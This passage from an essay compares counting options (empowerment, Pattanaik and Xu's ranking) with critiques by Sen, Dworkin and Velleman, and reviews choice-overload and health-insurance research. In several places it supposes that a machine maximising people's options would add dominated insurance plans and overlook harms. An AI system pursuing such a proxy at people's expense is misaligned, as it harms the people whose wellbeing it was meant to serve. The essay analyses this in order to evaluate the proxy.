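In the café example, soup, fish and tripe are worth 5, 7 and 2 to the customer. By the first axiom, the single-dish menus tie, so {soup} ~ {fish} ~ {tripe}. By independence, adding tripe to {soup} and {fish} gives {soup, tripe} ~ {fish, tripe}, and adding soup to {fish} and {tripe} gives {soup, fish} ~ {soup, tripe}, so all three pairs tie. Strict monotonicity puts {soup, tripe} above {soup}, which ties with {fish}, so soup and tripe together offer more freedom than fish alone. By independence again, adding fish to both {soup, tripe} and {soup} puts the full menu above {soup, fish}, and therefore above every pair.

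The same reasoning applies to longer menus. Given that single items tie and that adding a second item is an improvement, independence implies that menus of equal size tie and that a menu ranks above any menu with one item fewer. The proof doesn't use the customer's valuations. The table compares the resulting order with two rankings that do.

| Menu | Empowerment | Value of the best dish | Sum of the dishes' values |
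|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, fish, tripe | 1.58 bits | 7 | 14 |
| Soup, fish | 1 bit | 7 | 12 |
| Fish, tripe | 1 bit | 7 | 9 |
| Soup, tripe | 1 bit | 5 | 7 |
| Fish | 0 bits | 7 | 7 |
| Soup | 0 bits | 5 | 5 |
| Tripe | 0 bits | 2 | 2 |

When each choice has one certain outcome, empowerment gives the same ranking as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. Klyubin and his co-authors started from communication channels, and Pattanaik and Xu from liberal ideas about choice, but both ended up counting options. Empowerment therefore has a better claim to measure freedom than its origins in robotics suggest. The shared ranking also means that an objection to any of the theorem's axioms is an objection to empowerment as a measure of freedom. Pattanaik and Xu were themselves uneasy about counting, which they called a "naive principle".

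### Dreadful menus and identical cans

Sen objected that counting options ignores their quality. In Bhattacharya's account of the objection, someone choosing among great, terrific and wonderful options is freer than someone choosing among bad, awful and dismal ones, although a count would rate them equally free.

A defender of counting options can reply that the two people are equally free but differ in wellbeing. This reply is consistent, and it keeps freedom separate from wellbeing. Sen rejects it because he thinks freedom matters as the opportunity to live in ways that people have reason to value, and three dismal options offer hardly any such opportunity. The two sides disagree about what freedom is for, so adding another axiom will not settle the dispute.

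Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, blames the first axiom. She compares an option that brings good nutrition and basic liberties with one that brings starvation and severe restrictions, and denies that being confined to either is the same in terms of freedom. Without that axiom, each option x can have its own weight α(x), and a menu's freedom can be the sum of its weights:

A ≽ B if and only if Σ α(x) over A ≥ Σ α(x) over B

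The last column of the table is a ranking of this kind, with the customer's valuations as weights. Three excellent options now beat three dreadful ones. But soup and tripe together tie with fish, and enough bad options can outweigh a few good ones. If a dreadful option weighs 1 and an excellent one 10, then 31 dreadful options beat three excellent ones. Strict monotonicity also requires every weight to be positive, so adding the option to starve still makes a menu freer.

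The mathematics does not determine what the weights should be. Klemisch-Ahlert proves that every possible set of positive weights ranks two menus the same way only when one menu contains the other. Anyone comparing menus that merely overlap has to judge how good the options are, the kind of judgement that advocates of empowerment hoped to avoid.

Another objection concerns options that are nearly the same. Bhattacharya cites two cans of beer that differ only in their bar codes. The first axiom implies that a menu with only one can offers as much freedom as a menu with only a bottle of wine. Independence implies that adding the second can to both menus preserves the tie, so a choice between two identical beers offers as much freedom as a choice between beer and wine. Pattanaik and Xu saw this fault in their independence axiom. Empowerment avoids it for a drinker who can't tell the cans apart,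 because it counts only distinguishable outcomes. But if the drinker can read the bar codes, the second can adds a full bit of empowerment.

Counting options can also miss variety. Schmidt imagines César, who can choose a red or a white wine, and Tatiana, who can choose either of two large wine cellars. Each has two options, but Tatiana has more choice. Empowerment captures this difference if the horizon is long enough to include picking a bottle as well as a cellar.

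Klemisch-Ahlert deals with near-duplicates by measuring a menu's range. She treats options as points in a space of measurable features, such as the pay and hours of different jobs. A new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the smallest convex region that contains the old ones. For a single feature, this means it must be above the current highest value or below the lowest. By this standard, a heater that can be set to 10 or 30 degrees gives its owner as much freedom as one that can also be set to 20, the only comfortable setting. One of her reasons for using range is that people who choose repeatedly can average their choices, but this applies better to a household budget than to heating a bedroom. Her measure also doesn't change when the whole menu shifts. If every available job paid the same amount less, nobody would count as less free, so Sen's objection applies again.

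Carter wants to measure the variety of options without judging what is valuable. *Ian Carter’s non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* explains why this is difficult. Options are diverse if they differ significantly, but which differences are significant seems to depend on what people care about. For example, a stock clerk cares about a bottle's bar code, while a collector cares about its vintage. Carter maintains that a purely empirical measure can still account for diversity.

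A third approach is based on what people could reasonably want. Foster's *Notes on Effective Freedom* ranks menus using a collection of possible preferences. One menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another if, for every set of preferences in the collection, its best item is at least as good as the other's. Suppose a café's customers may prefer fish to soup or soup to fish, but all of them put tripe last. Adding soup to a menu of fish then increases effective freedom, but adding tripe to a menu of both does not. A menu with only fish and a menu with only soup cannot be ranked against each other. If the collection holds a single set of preferences, a menu is worth as much as its best item, as in the standard economic argument. If it holds every conceivable taste, adding tripe also increases effective freedom.

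This handles the café well, but someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable. It also brings freedom closer to welfare. Dowding and John's *The value of choice in public policy* (2009) describes a dilemma in which concentrating on the better alternatives means defining choice by welfare, which is also counter-intuitive. Gravel's *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* shows that if preferences supplement a ranking by freedom, as Sen suggests, the combined ranking is guaranteed to be transitive only when the person's preferences already agree with the ranking by freedom. Otherwise, A can be ranked at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, without A being ranked at least as good as C.

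Schmidt accepts a compromise in which every option adds something, but an option adds more if it is better or opens up further options. On this view, a fiftieth brand of bottled water adds almost nothing, while a first car adds a great deal. This seems the most sensible of the proposed fixes, but like the others it needs an account of what is good for people. Others doubt that freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, sets out five conditions that should hold if it is, and derives a paradox from them.

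### Dworkin's case against more choice

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, thought it rational to want more liberty because nobody has to use it, "nor does a person suffer from greater liberty". Gerald Dworkin replied in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988), which he first published in 1982. In *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement*, Annegarn (2014) goes through Dworkin's arguments and applies them to a future in which parents can improve an embryo's genes.

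Dworkin considers the case most favorable to his opponents, in which a new option is added to the existing ones, other things being equal. He therefore excludes comparisons between a short menu and a longer one made up of different things. He also excludes additions that make people less likely to get what they want, as when more horses enter a race and a bet becomes harder to win, and additions that happen to come with a large bill.

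One drawback of having more options is the effort of deciding. If choosing from menu A takes effort c(A), and its best item is worth V(A), the menu is worth V(A) − c(A). Adding duck to the café's menu raises V from 7 to 9, but if the extra thought takes effort equal to 3, the customer ends up with 6. She could ignore the duck, but she would first have to know that it wasn't worth considering. This effort hardly matters at lunch, but it matters a good deal when people choose houses or schools. Annegarn points out that a family with an allocated council house doesn't have to make it.

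Having more options also brings what Dworkin calls "psychic costs". Parents who decline genetic enhancement can skip the technical research, but they still have to satisfy themselves that declining was right.

New options, such as prenatal testing, also make people answerable for what used to be chance. Dworkin writes that once he knows he has a choice, "my failure to choose now counts against me". Parents who left their child's genes to chance would be making a decision they might have to defend for as long as the child lived. A right to privacy can have a similar effect. Michael Green's class at Pomona College spent most of a session on cases in which control over information about oneself might be bad for the person who has it. For example, someone who can show an employer their medical records may have to explain why they won't.

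Responsibility for a choice brings pressure to conform. Besides tests for Down's syndrome, Dworkin discusses tests that let parents learn the sex of a foetus and abort it if they wanted the other sex. Annegarn quotes Wei Xing Zhu's research on births in China, in which the normal ratio is given as 103 to 107 boys for every 100 girls. The ratio is highest in countries where sons are preferred, the technology is easy to get and families are small. The figures show that many people use the option when they have it, but not how many of those parents wanted a son themselves and how many gave in to a grandparent.

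Athletes face a harsher version of this problem when a few competitors take steroids. The others remain free to abstain, but only by giving up goals they have trained towards for years. Annegarn borrows the phrase "free choice under pressure" to describe their position.

New options can also change old ones. Dworkin points out that if the law lets people work on the Sabbath, nobody can work six days a week knowing that everyone else will rest on the seventh. An economist could object that this replaces one option with another rather than simply adding one. The objection is fair, but it makes the principle that more options are better less useful. Almost any option that a whole society gains will change what some existing option means, so cases where everything else stays the same may be rare.

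These examples are also a reply to Rawls. A person can decline to use a liberty, but if everyone has it, that person still lives among others who use it. The Pomona notes give pollution and drug use as examples of liberties that most people would rather nobody had.

Dworkin still thinks choice has value. It helps people get what they want, and choosing can be enjoyable, as when people shop for fun. He also says choice has constitutive value, meaning that it is part of something larger that people value. "What makes a life ours is that it is shaped by our choices", he writes. He defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them, and nobody could exercise it without alternatives.

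So Dworkin is not a pure instrumentalist, and on the school planner he may side with the families. But his view doesn't support maximising options. A person's life can be their own if they chose their work from ten careers, and an eleventh wouldn't make it more so. Annegarn is therefore wrong to infer that each new option adds to constitutive value. Schmidt lists Dworkin among the supporters of what he calls the Sufficiency View, which holds that expanding choice is an important goal only up to roughly the level that well-off people in rich liberal countries already have.

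### What defenders of freedom can answer

The harms Dworkin describes may show only that freedom has drawbacks. Someone who regards freedom as a separate good can agree that a particular option leaves people worse off overall and still count its removal as a loss. Schmidt holds this view. He argues that expanding choice should remain an important goal even when people have much more of it than they do now, but he accepts that societies must sometimes give up choice for other things.

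Defenders can also dispute whether responsibility is a drawback. Being answerable for what happens comes with having an effect on it, and Hurka treats that effect as the point of having options. A parent who wishes that a decision had been left to chance may reasonably dislike the burden, but most of the choices that make a life one's own carry the same burden. Pressure from relatives is different because other people impose it. The natural remedy is often to protect those who refuse, which leaves the option open to people who need it.

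Whoever removes an option also has to know that it won't be needed, and Carter's argument rests on how rarely anyone knows this. Dworkin himself noticed that people might wish an option had never existed and still resist anyone who tried to take it away. This is a reason to be more cautious about withdrawing options than about introducing them.

These replies show that freedom can be worth having even when it makes life harder. But they don't support using options as a measure of wellbeing, because they depend on treating freedom and wellbeing as separate.

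### Where the three views part

Dworkin says that an extra option can harm a person even if they never use it. Defenders of freedom as a separate good can agree, since on their view a new option can increase a person's freedom and still lower their wellbeing. Cannell's view can account for less of this harm. A new option that leaves a person's other options intact cannot reduce their power, so a machine that maximised power would count the harm only if the person later lost some ability as a result. It would not count the distress of parents who lie awake over a decision but can still do everything they could do before.

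The views also rely on people's preferences to different degrees. Pattanaik and Xu's ranking doesn't use them. Cannell's machine doesn't need to learn people's long-term preferences, but its benefits depend on them, because people will use whatever power it gives them to pursue what they want. Dworkin needs preferences to judge whether an option's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and his account of autonomy gives him a reason to trust preferences people still hold after reflection more than passing desires. Sen is warier of preferences because deprived people may have learned to want little, so he asks what people have reason to value.

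The last disagreement is about options that people never use. Suppose the resident who could have taken the night train out of town dies at ninety without ever boarding it. For Cannell, the train was insurance while her future was uncertain, and that reason to value it ended when she died. For Carter and Sen, she was freer all those years because she could have left. Dworkin would ask whether she ever considered leaving, because a life spent in one town is more fully her own if she chose to stay.

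## Whether long menus leave people worse off

Dworkin's point that deciding takes effort applies to everyday purchases such as breakfast cereal. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that a typical Western grocery store sells 275 kinds of cereal and 285 kinds of cookies. Psychologists call the possible harm from such long menus "choice overload".

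A long menu may stop people from choosing anything, leave them less satisfied with what they choose, or lead them to choose something objectively worse, such as an insurance plan that costs more and pays out no more. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, a shopper who goes home without jam may be no worse off, and someone who overpays for insurance every year may be content.

A choice among 24 distinguishable jams gives 4.6 bits of empowerment, and a choice among 6 gives 2.6. If long menus regularly harm people, a machine that aims to give people more options will regularly harm them too.

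### Jams, chocolates and essays

The psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper started the modern research with *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000). They displayed either 6 or 24 exotic jams on a tasting table in an upscale Californian grocery store. Everyone who came to the table received a coupon for $1 off any jam of the same brand. The larger display attracted 60% of passers-by and the smaller one 40%. But only 3% of the people who stopped at the larger display bought a jam with the coupon, compared with 30% at the smaller one. So for every 100 people who walked past, about 12 bought jam when there were 6 kinds and about 2 when there were 24.

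In a laboratory experiment, Iyengar and Lepper asked people to choose from either 6 or 30 chocolates. People with 30 chocolates enjoyed choosing more, but also found it more difficult and frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 among people who chose from 6. Participants could then take their payment in money or as a box of chocolates. Only 12% of those who had seen 30 chocolates took the box, compared with 48% of those who had seen 6.

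In a third study, Iyengar and Lepper gave students a list of either 6 or 30 essay topics. Students with the short list were more likely to hand in an essay (74% against 60%), and their essays were also better.

*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) collects several explanations for results like these. In a larger assortment, the best options are more alike, so it is harder to choose between them and easier to regret rejecting the runner-up. People may also expect more from 30 chocolates than from 6, and then be disappointed by the one they choose. Some may foresee this difficulty, regret or disappointment and decide not to choose.

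The jam experiment is the most famous study of long menus, but it reveals little about wellbeing, because a sale benefits the shop and the shoppers who bought nothing kept their money. Failing to choose matters more when people are saving for retirement. Misuraca and colleagues describe a later study of 800,000 American employees whose workplace savings plans offered between 2 and 59 investment funds. Participation was highest in plans with fewer than 10 funds and lowest in those with 59. But employers chose how many funds to offer, so firms with long menus may also have differed in pay or workforce.

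### Failed replications and an average near zero

Benjamin Scheibehenne tried to reproduce the jam result in an upscale German supermarket. He tested 504 people, about twice as many as Iyengar and Lepper, and found no sign of overload. His dissertation, *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, reports three such attempts with 850 people in total, and none showed an effect. Rainer Greifeneder repeated the chocolate experiment and found no difference between short and long menus.

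Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Peter Todd then gathered every experiment they could find, including unpublished ones. They had 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 people. On average, the short menus had 7 options and the long ones 34. To put satisfaction ratings and purchases on a common scale, they calculated for each comparison

d = (M_small − M_large) / SD

where M_small and M_large are the average outcomes with the short and the long menu, and SD is the typical spread among people with the same menu. A positive d means that the short menu did better. The original jam experiment has a d of 0.77 and the chocolate experiment 0.88, while the German jam experiment has a d of 0.02.

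The average across all 63 comparisons was also 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. With an effect of that size, the average person with the short menu does better than about 51% of people with the long one. Values were about 0.27 higher in published experiments than in unpublished ones, so journals probably favoured positive results. Overload was also smaller in newer experiments than in older ones.

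Scheibehenne and colleagues estimate that 68% of the variation in results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. When they left out the six highest and six lowest results, that figure fell to 22% and the average effect stayed near zero. A few large effects in both directions therefore caused most of the disagreement.

Many of the experiments were also too small to be conclusive on their own. The average comparison had 80 participants. An experiment with two groups of 40 has a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, but will usually miss a smaller one.

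These results rule out the idea that a menu's length alone does substantial harm to most people. Long menus could still harm some people in some situations, because an average can hide opposite effects in different groups. In a 2003 experiment by Alexander Chernev, people chose from 4 or 16 chocolates. Those with a clear idea of their ideal chocolate held more firmly to their choice after seeing the long menu (d = −0.36), while the others held more firmly to theirs after seeing the short one (d = 0.72).

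### How two meta-analyses can both be right

Five years later, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations from 7,202 people. They found more support for choice overload and identified four conditions that make it more likely. The examples in the table come from experiments reviewed by Scheibehenne and colleagues and by Misuraca and colleagues.

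| Condition | When overload is more likely | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice set complexity | The options are hard to rank | All are attractive and none is clearly the best |
| Decision task difficulty | The circumstances make choosing hard | People have little time or must justify their choice |
| Preference uncertainty | People don't know what they want | The products are unfamiliar |
| Decision goal | People want to decide with little effort | They need to buy something and aren't just browsing |

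Chernev and colleagues also found a significant overall effect once they took these conditions into account. This is compatible with the earlier average of 0.02 because the two results were calculated differently. Scheibehenne and colleagues averaged over whatever mix of easy and hard choices researchers had happened to test, while an overall effect that accounts for the conditions depends on the mix assumed in the analysis.

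In Greifeneder's experiments, when pencils differed in only one feature, people were slightly more satisfied after choosing from 30 than from 6 (d = −0.12). When the pencils differed in six features, people were much more satisfied after choosing from 6 (d = 0.81). If seven of eight experiments used the one-feature pencils and the eighth used the six-feature pencils, the average effect would be almost exactly zero. That average would be correct, but long menus of the more complicated pencils would still leave people less satisfied.

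McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, built a statistical model that handles this variety better than either of the earlier analyses. When one paper reports several results, they tend to resemble each other because they share a laboratory, materials and sometimes participants. Treating them as unrelated exaggerates the amount of evidence, so the model allows for variation at five levels, the highest being the paper. It also estimates separate effects for six measures of overload and lets the four conditions interact.

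McShane and Böckenholt found that overload varies substantially with the conditions and with the outcome researchers measure. This partly supports Chernev and colleagues, but it also counts against one of their conclusions, that satisfaction, regret, putting off a choice and wanting to switch are equally good, interchangeable measures of overload. If McShane and Böckenholt are right, evidence that long menus make people put off choosing does not show that long menus make them unhappy.

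Another way to reconcile the findings is to look at how satisfaction changes with menu length. Two options are usually better than one, so if a very long menu is worse than a moderate one, satisfaction must rise and then fall as the menu grows. Zhang and Xu (2021) point out in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* that nearly all the experiments compare just two menu sizes, which is too few to reveal a peak.

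Suppose people's satisfaction falls off equally on either side of their best menu size, and an experiment compares 6 options with 24. People who do best with 10 options will prefer the menu of 6, because it is closer to their best size. Those who do best with 20 will prefer the menu of 24. Those who do best with 15 will like both menus equally, because 6 and 24 are equally far from 15. All three groups can suffer from overload, but the experiment will detect it only in the first group.

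Zhang and Xu argue that the results could conflict in this way only if there is a peak whose position shifts with the person or the task. They regard this as strong evidence that overload exists. Scheibehenne and colleagues had looked for a peak by fitting a single curve to all the experiments, and the curve explained only 2% of the variation. But a single curve is a poor way to find the peak if it moves from one experiment to the next.

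There is still reason to be cautious about the four conditions, because they are broad and researchers identified them largely by looking back at experiments with conflicting results. When a new experiment finds no overload, someone can nearly always suggest that the task was too easy or the participants knew too well what they wanted. Scheibehenne and colleagues found no set of conditions that reliably produced overload. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers used the conditions to predict the results of new experiments.

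Some of the conditions that cause overload can be changed without removing any options. Misuraca and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose from 6 or 24 mobile phones. Overload appeared only when the phones had no brand names. Sorting a long menu into categories also reduced overload, even with uninformative labels such as A and B. A better-organised menu gives the same number of bits as a muddled one, so a count of options would not reflect the improvement.

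### Online shoppers and mental-health exercises

UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes a much larger experiment on the marketplaces of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Xiaoyang Long, Jiankun Sun and colleagues studied shoppers who had asked a seller about a product but had not bought anything within five minutes. These shoppers received an automatic message recommending one to four products, always starting with the one they had asked about. More than 1.6 million people viewed the messages over two months in 2020.

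Adding a second product to the original led more people to click and buy, but adding a third or fourth reduced both clicks and purchases. About two-thirds of the fall in purchases came from people who did not begin a new search. The fall was larger for expensive products and on weekdays, and choice overload was strongest for beauty products, electronics, and food and drink.

This experiment was large enough that its result is unlikely to be due to chance, and the shoppers were spending their own money. But like the jam experiment, it measured sales, and some of the people who bought nothing may have been better off for it. It also did not change what people could buy. Someone whose message showed one product could still search the whole marketplace, so everyone was equally empowered. The experiment shows that the products a seller displays can affect people's behaviour even when their options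 stay the same.

The result also fits poorly with one popular explanation of overload. Misuraca and colleagues attribute overload to the limits of working memory, which holds about seven items, but few people need to strain their memory to compare three products. The Alibaba researchers suggest instead that shoppers expected to regret a wrong choice and preferred not to start choosing.

In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, Yeung, Leung and colleagues (2025) offered 652 people in Hong Kong, most of them young, short mental-health exercises that should benefit them, such as mindful breathing and writing a kind letter to oneself. Each person saw 1, 4 or 16 exercises and could decline them all. The researchers drew the shorter menus at random from the same 16 exercises, so the average quality was the same at every length, an important advantage over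 studies in which long menus may also contain worse options.

| Exercises offered | Chose to practise | Satisfaction with the decision, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8% | 4.41 |
| 4 | 50.7% | 4.66 |
| 16 | 55.8% | 4.80 |

Offering people 4exercises instead of 1 doubled the share who practised. Increasing the number from 4 to 16 made no statistically significant difference to either outcome. The number of options also had no significant effect on how satisfied people were with the exercise they chose, or on how much they thought it had improved their state of mind.

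Yeung and colleagues predicted that anxious people would do worse with 16 exercises, because anxiety uses up some of the attention needed to compare them. They found tentative signs of the opposite. Among people with more symptoms of anxiety, those who chose from 16 exercises were more satisfied with their choice and thought it had helped them more. The researchers suggest that people in greater distress may have had more to gain from finding an exercise that suited them. This finding comes from a single session and needs to be replicated, but it suggests that distressed people do not always need shorter menus.

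Equal increases in empowerment brought very unequal benefits. Counting only the exercises, each fourfold increase in the menu added 2 bits of empowerment. The first 2 bits raised the share of people practising by 26 percentage points, and the next 2 raised it by at most 5. This is evidence that extra options soon stop helping, but it doesn't show that they do harm.

In many places, people have too few options for long menus to be a problem. Researchers asked 7,436 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States whether they had more or less choice than they wanted in six areas of life. In most areas in most countries, people more often said they had too little. Only Americans commonly reported having too much. Having too little choice was also more closely linked to dissatisfaction than having too much.

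Surveys that link dissatisfaction to a lack of choice cannot show that the lack of choice caused the dissatisfaction, since unhappy people may be more likely to judge their options inadequate. People may also fail to notice when a long menu leads them to choose badly. But the survey answers are a reason not to generalise from findings in American supermarkets. Shortening menus everywhere would harm many people who already have too little choice.

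### What people lose when they choose health insurance

Satisfaction with a chocolate is a matter of taste, so experiments with chocolates rarely show whether anyone has made a mistake. Health insurance offers a clearer test because two plans that are otherwise identical can be compared by their total cost. People pay a premium whether or not they fall ill, and often there is also a deductible, the amount they must spend on their own care before the insurer starts to pay.

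Suppose one health plan has a $1,000 deductible, and a second has a $500 deductible but costs $600 more in premiums. Someone who never sees a doctor pays $600 more with the second plan. Someone with large medical bills saves $500 on the deductible but still pays $100 more overall. Economists call the second plan dominated because it costs more whatever happens.

Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied 23,894 employees of an American firm that offered a large menu of health insurance plans. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how they split medical costs between employee and insurer. Nearly every plan with a lower deductible was dominated by an otherwise identical plan with a higher one. Most employees nevertheless chose dominated plans, and they overspent by the equivalent of 24% of their premiums. In an earlier version, *Do Individuals Make Sensible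 Health Insurance Decisions* (2015), the same researchers calculated that most employees would have done better if the firm had enrolled them all in the plan with the best average value.

Bhargava (2015) used hypothetical choices to test whether the length of the menu was to blame. Most participants still chose dominated plans when they had only four options, which differed only in price and deductible. A long menu made the problem somewhat worse, but most people could not work out basic differences in value between plans. They seem to have chosen plans that matched how healthy or cautious they felt, without comparing what each would cost. Someone who expects to be ill may think a low deductible is obviously right, even when the extra premium exceeds anything it could save.

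Some employees may have had good reason to choose a low deductible. A person with no savings may prefer paying an extra $50 every month to facing an unexpected $1,000 bill. But this does not explain why so many people were unable to compare the plans.

People can make this mistake even when they have only two options. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, compared the high-deductible and low-deductible plans that American employers offer. At roughly half of the firms, the high-deductible plan was the better financial choice across a wide range of medical needs, and it typically saved employees more than $500 a year. This is probably because people who expect high medical bills tend to choose the low-deductible plan, which raises its average cost, and employers pass the difference on to everyone who chooses it.

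In *When Less is More*, Jason Abaluck and Jonathan Gruber (2022) looked more directly at the number of plans, using enrolment records and medical claims for school employees in Oregon, where districts offered different numbers of plans. They found that the average employee could have saved $600 by switching to a cheaper plan. Employees did not weigh a dollar of premiums the same as a dollar of medical bills. When they did switch, they were too likely to choose a plan listed near their old one on the spreadsheet describing the options.

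An earlier version, *Improving the Quality of Choices in Health Insurance Markets* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2016), compared three remedies for poor choices of health plan. Encouraging people to reconsider their plans seemed unlikely to help, because those who switched did not generally choose well. In a randomised trial, software that recommended plans had little effect, largely because people avoided its recommendations. Shorter menus significantly reduced both the savings people missed and their total costs.

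Longer menus left people worse off because the plans on them were worse on average, and people did not choose well enough to avoid the bad ones. The cause was not less skilful choosing from long menus. Suppose a district offers three plans, which cost an employee $0, $200 and $400 more than the best plan. Someone who picks at random loses $200 on average. If the district adds two plans that cost $800 and $1,000 more than the best one, the average loss rises to $480, even though the employee still picks at random.

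Adding the two bad plans raises empowerment from 1.6 to 2.3 bits. It doesn't change the menu's value in the economists' formula, because the best plan is still available. Neither calculation accounts for the mistakes people make.

Shortening the menu helps only if someone removes the bad plans. If the district dropped two of the five plans at random, a random chooser would still lose $480 on average, and a careful employee might find the best plan gone. Judging which plans are bad takes little more than arithmetic when they differ only in cost. It is much harder when they cover different doctors or drugs, because a plan that wastes most employees' money may be the only one that suits a few.

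American officials have begun to act on findings like these. Some states restrict or standardise the plans that insurers may sell. In 2021, as Li, Liu and Sydnor recount, President Biden ordered the federal health department to look for ways to standardise plans and limit their number on its online marketplaces. Standardising plans seems safer than limiting their number, because it makes them easier to compare and officials do not have to guess how many plans people can cope with. A good default could also protect people who make no choice.

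### How far this counts against counting options

Choice overload, in the narrow sense of harm caused by the number of options, is a modest objection to using empowerment as a proxy for wellbeing. Its average effect in experiments is near zero, many people want more choice than they have, and organising the options better can relieve some of the harm. A machine that gave people more options would often help them, especially if they started with one or two.

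The insurance studies are a more serious problem because they involve real money, and people who lose it may never notice. A machine that maximised the number of distinguishable outcomes would have a reason to add dominated plans and no reason to remove them. Cannell could answer that overpaying leaves people with less money and therefore less power. But the original measure ignores people's habits, so it would still rate the long menu as more empowering. To count the loss, the machine would need to predict which plan each person will choose. Measures of goal attainment that allow for human error try to do this.

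Researchers do not yet know how often a long menu of good options harms people in choices that matter. Few studies separate the length of a menu from its quality and also measure the consequences. An experiment could do both with real health plans or retirement funds by randomly offering people 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 options, with the same best option on every menu. For half the participants, the additional options would be nearly as good as the best one, and for the other half they would be clearly worse. Some people with long menus would first see a short list, with the rest one click away.

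The researchers would record who failed to choose, how much money people lost, and how satisfied they were with their choice and with their lives a year later. They could refund the losses at the end so that nobody lost money because of a bad menu. They would need about 1,600 people in each group, 20 times as many as in a typical overload experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.1 between any two groups.

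If long menus left people worse off only when the added options were bad, those options could be improved or removed, and long menus of good options could stay. If people also did worse with 32 good options than with 8, the number of options would be a poor guide to wellbeing even when every option was worth having. If showing people a short list of the best options first prevented most of the harm, they could still keep all 32.

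## Options that harm the people who have them

Some options harm people who never use them, or who use them for good reasons, whereas a bad insurance plan costs money only when someone signs up for it. In *Against the Right to Die*, the philosopher David Velleman (1992) borrows Dworkin's example of a night cashier in a convenience store who would rather not be able to open the safe. He would be right to open it if a robber pointed a gun at him, but robbers know he would, so being able to open it puts him at risk.

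### When other people react to an option

Being able to open a safe can hurt a cashier. In an invented example, the safe holds $1,000, and a robber counts the risk of arrest as a $300 cost. For the cashier, a quiet night is worth 0, opening the safe under threat is worth −20, and failing to open it is worth −100 because the robber may hurt him.

| Situation | What the robber expects to gain | What happens | Result for the cashier |
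|---|---|---|---|
| The cashier can open the safe | $700 | The robber comes and the cashier opens it | −20 |
| He can't, and the robber knows | −$300 | The robber stays away | 0 |
| He can't, but the robber thinks he can | $700 | The robber comes and the safe stays shut | −100 |

A cashier who knows the combination makes no mistake when he opens the safe, but he is worse off than one who visibly lacks it. Being unable to open the safe protects a cashier only if robbers know about it. A robber who thinks the cashier can open the safe with probability q expects to gain 1,000q − 300 dollars, so he will come whenever q is above 0.3. A cashier without the combination is therefore in danger if many of his colleagues have it, and a shop with a time lock benefits from putting up a sign that says so.

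Knowing the combination to a safe raises a cashier's empowerment, because he can now open the safe as well as leave it closed. It can also harm him, because a robber decides whether to come based on whether the cashier can open the safe. The economists' formula for the value of a menu of options misses this harm too, because it doesn't account for the menu's effect on the robber's decision.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* why an inability can be an advantage in negotiation. He imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000, and a seller who knows it. The buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gains $4,000.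 Without the bet, he might have given in at $19,000 and gained only $1,000.

Union officials can do something similar before wage talks by persuading their members that the company could easily pay $2 an hour and that only incompetent negotiators would accept less. The officials then cannot settle for $1.60 even if they want to, and the company faces a strike that the union can no longer prevent.

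These tactics are risky. If the seller has meanwhile bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale. The seller could also offer the third person a little money to cancel the bet. And Schelling's buyer can commit himself only if the law enforces such bets, so he does best with an extra option before the negotiation and fewer options during it.

A new option can also remove an existing one without anyone making a threat. In another of Velleman's examples, a dinner invitation lets the guest choose between going and declining, but the guest can no longer miss the dinner without having declined. Suppose that an evening without an invitation is worth 5 to the guest, going to the dinner is worth 3 and declining is worth 1. Once invited, the guest will rightly go, but would have been better off without the invitation. The argument that larger menus never hurt does not apply, because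 the uninvited evening is no longer on the menu. Asking people whether they would like an invitation doesn't help, since the question usually puts them in the same position.

### Velleman on the right to die

Velleman's main concern is euthanasia. He believes that death can benefit some patients and that doctors can have a moral duty to help them die, but he objects to giving patients a legal right to that help. To set aside the worry that some would choose death by mistake, he assumes that every patient would judge correctly whether death was better than living on with the option open.

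People ordinarily treat a sick person's existence as a given that the person has to cope with. Once the person has a formal option to die, others may see each further month of life as the person's choice, and they can ask for reasons. *'Alive by default'* (2019), a later assessment of the argument, describes this as the burden of justifying one's continued existence to one's peers to seem reasonable.

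Velleman thinks the burden is heaviest for those least able to bear it. Seriously ill people may have little left to enjoy except the company of others, which they risk losing if those others stop seeing them as reasonable. They often most want to convince the relatives who provide or pay for their care. Even if the relatives say nothing, the patient will guess what they think, because the conversation is so full of taboos. A patient who finds life worth living might then rationally choose to die, and would have been best off without the choice.

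He compares this with duelling in a society obsessed with honour. Most people who duel do so because refusing would disgrace them. If duelling isn't an option, nobody can be disgraced for refusing, so that reason for fighting disappears.

Velleman denies that his argument is paternalistic. He would withhold the option of assisted death because the offer itself harms patients, whereas a paternalist would withhold it because patients might use it badly. He would allow doctors to help consenting patients die, but would not require them to do so on request.

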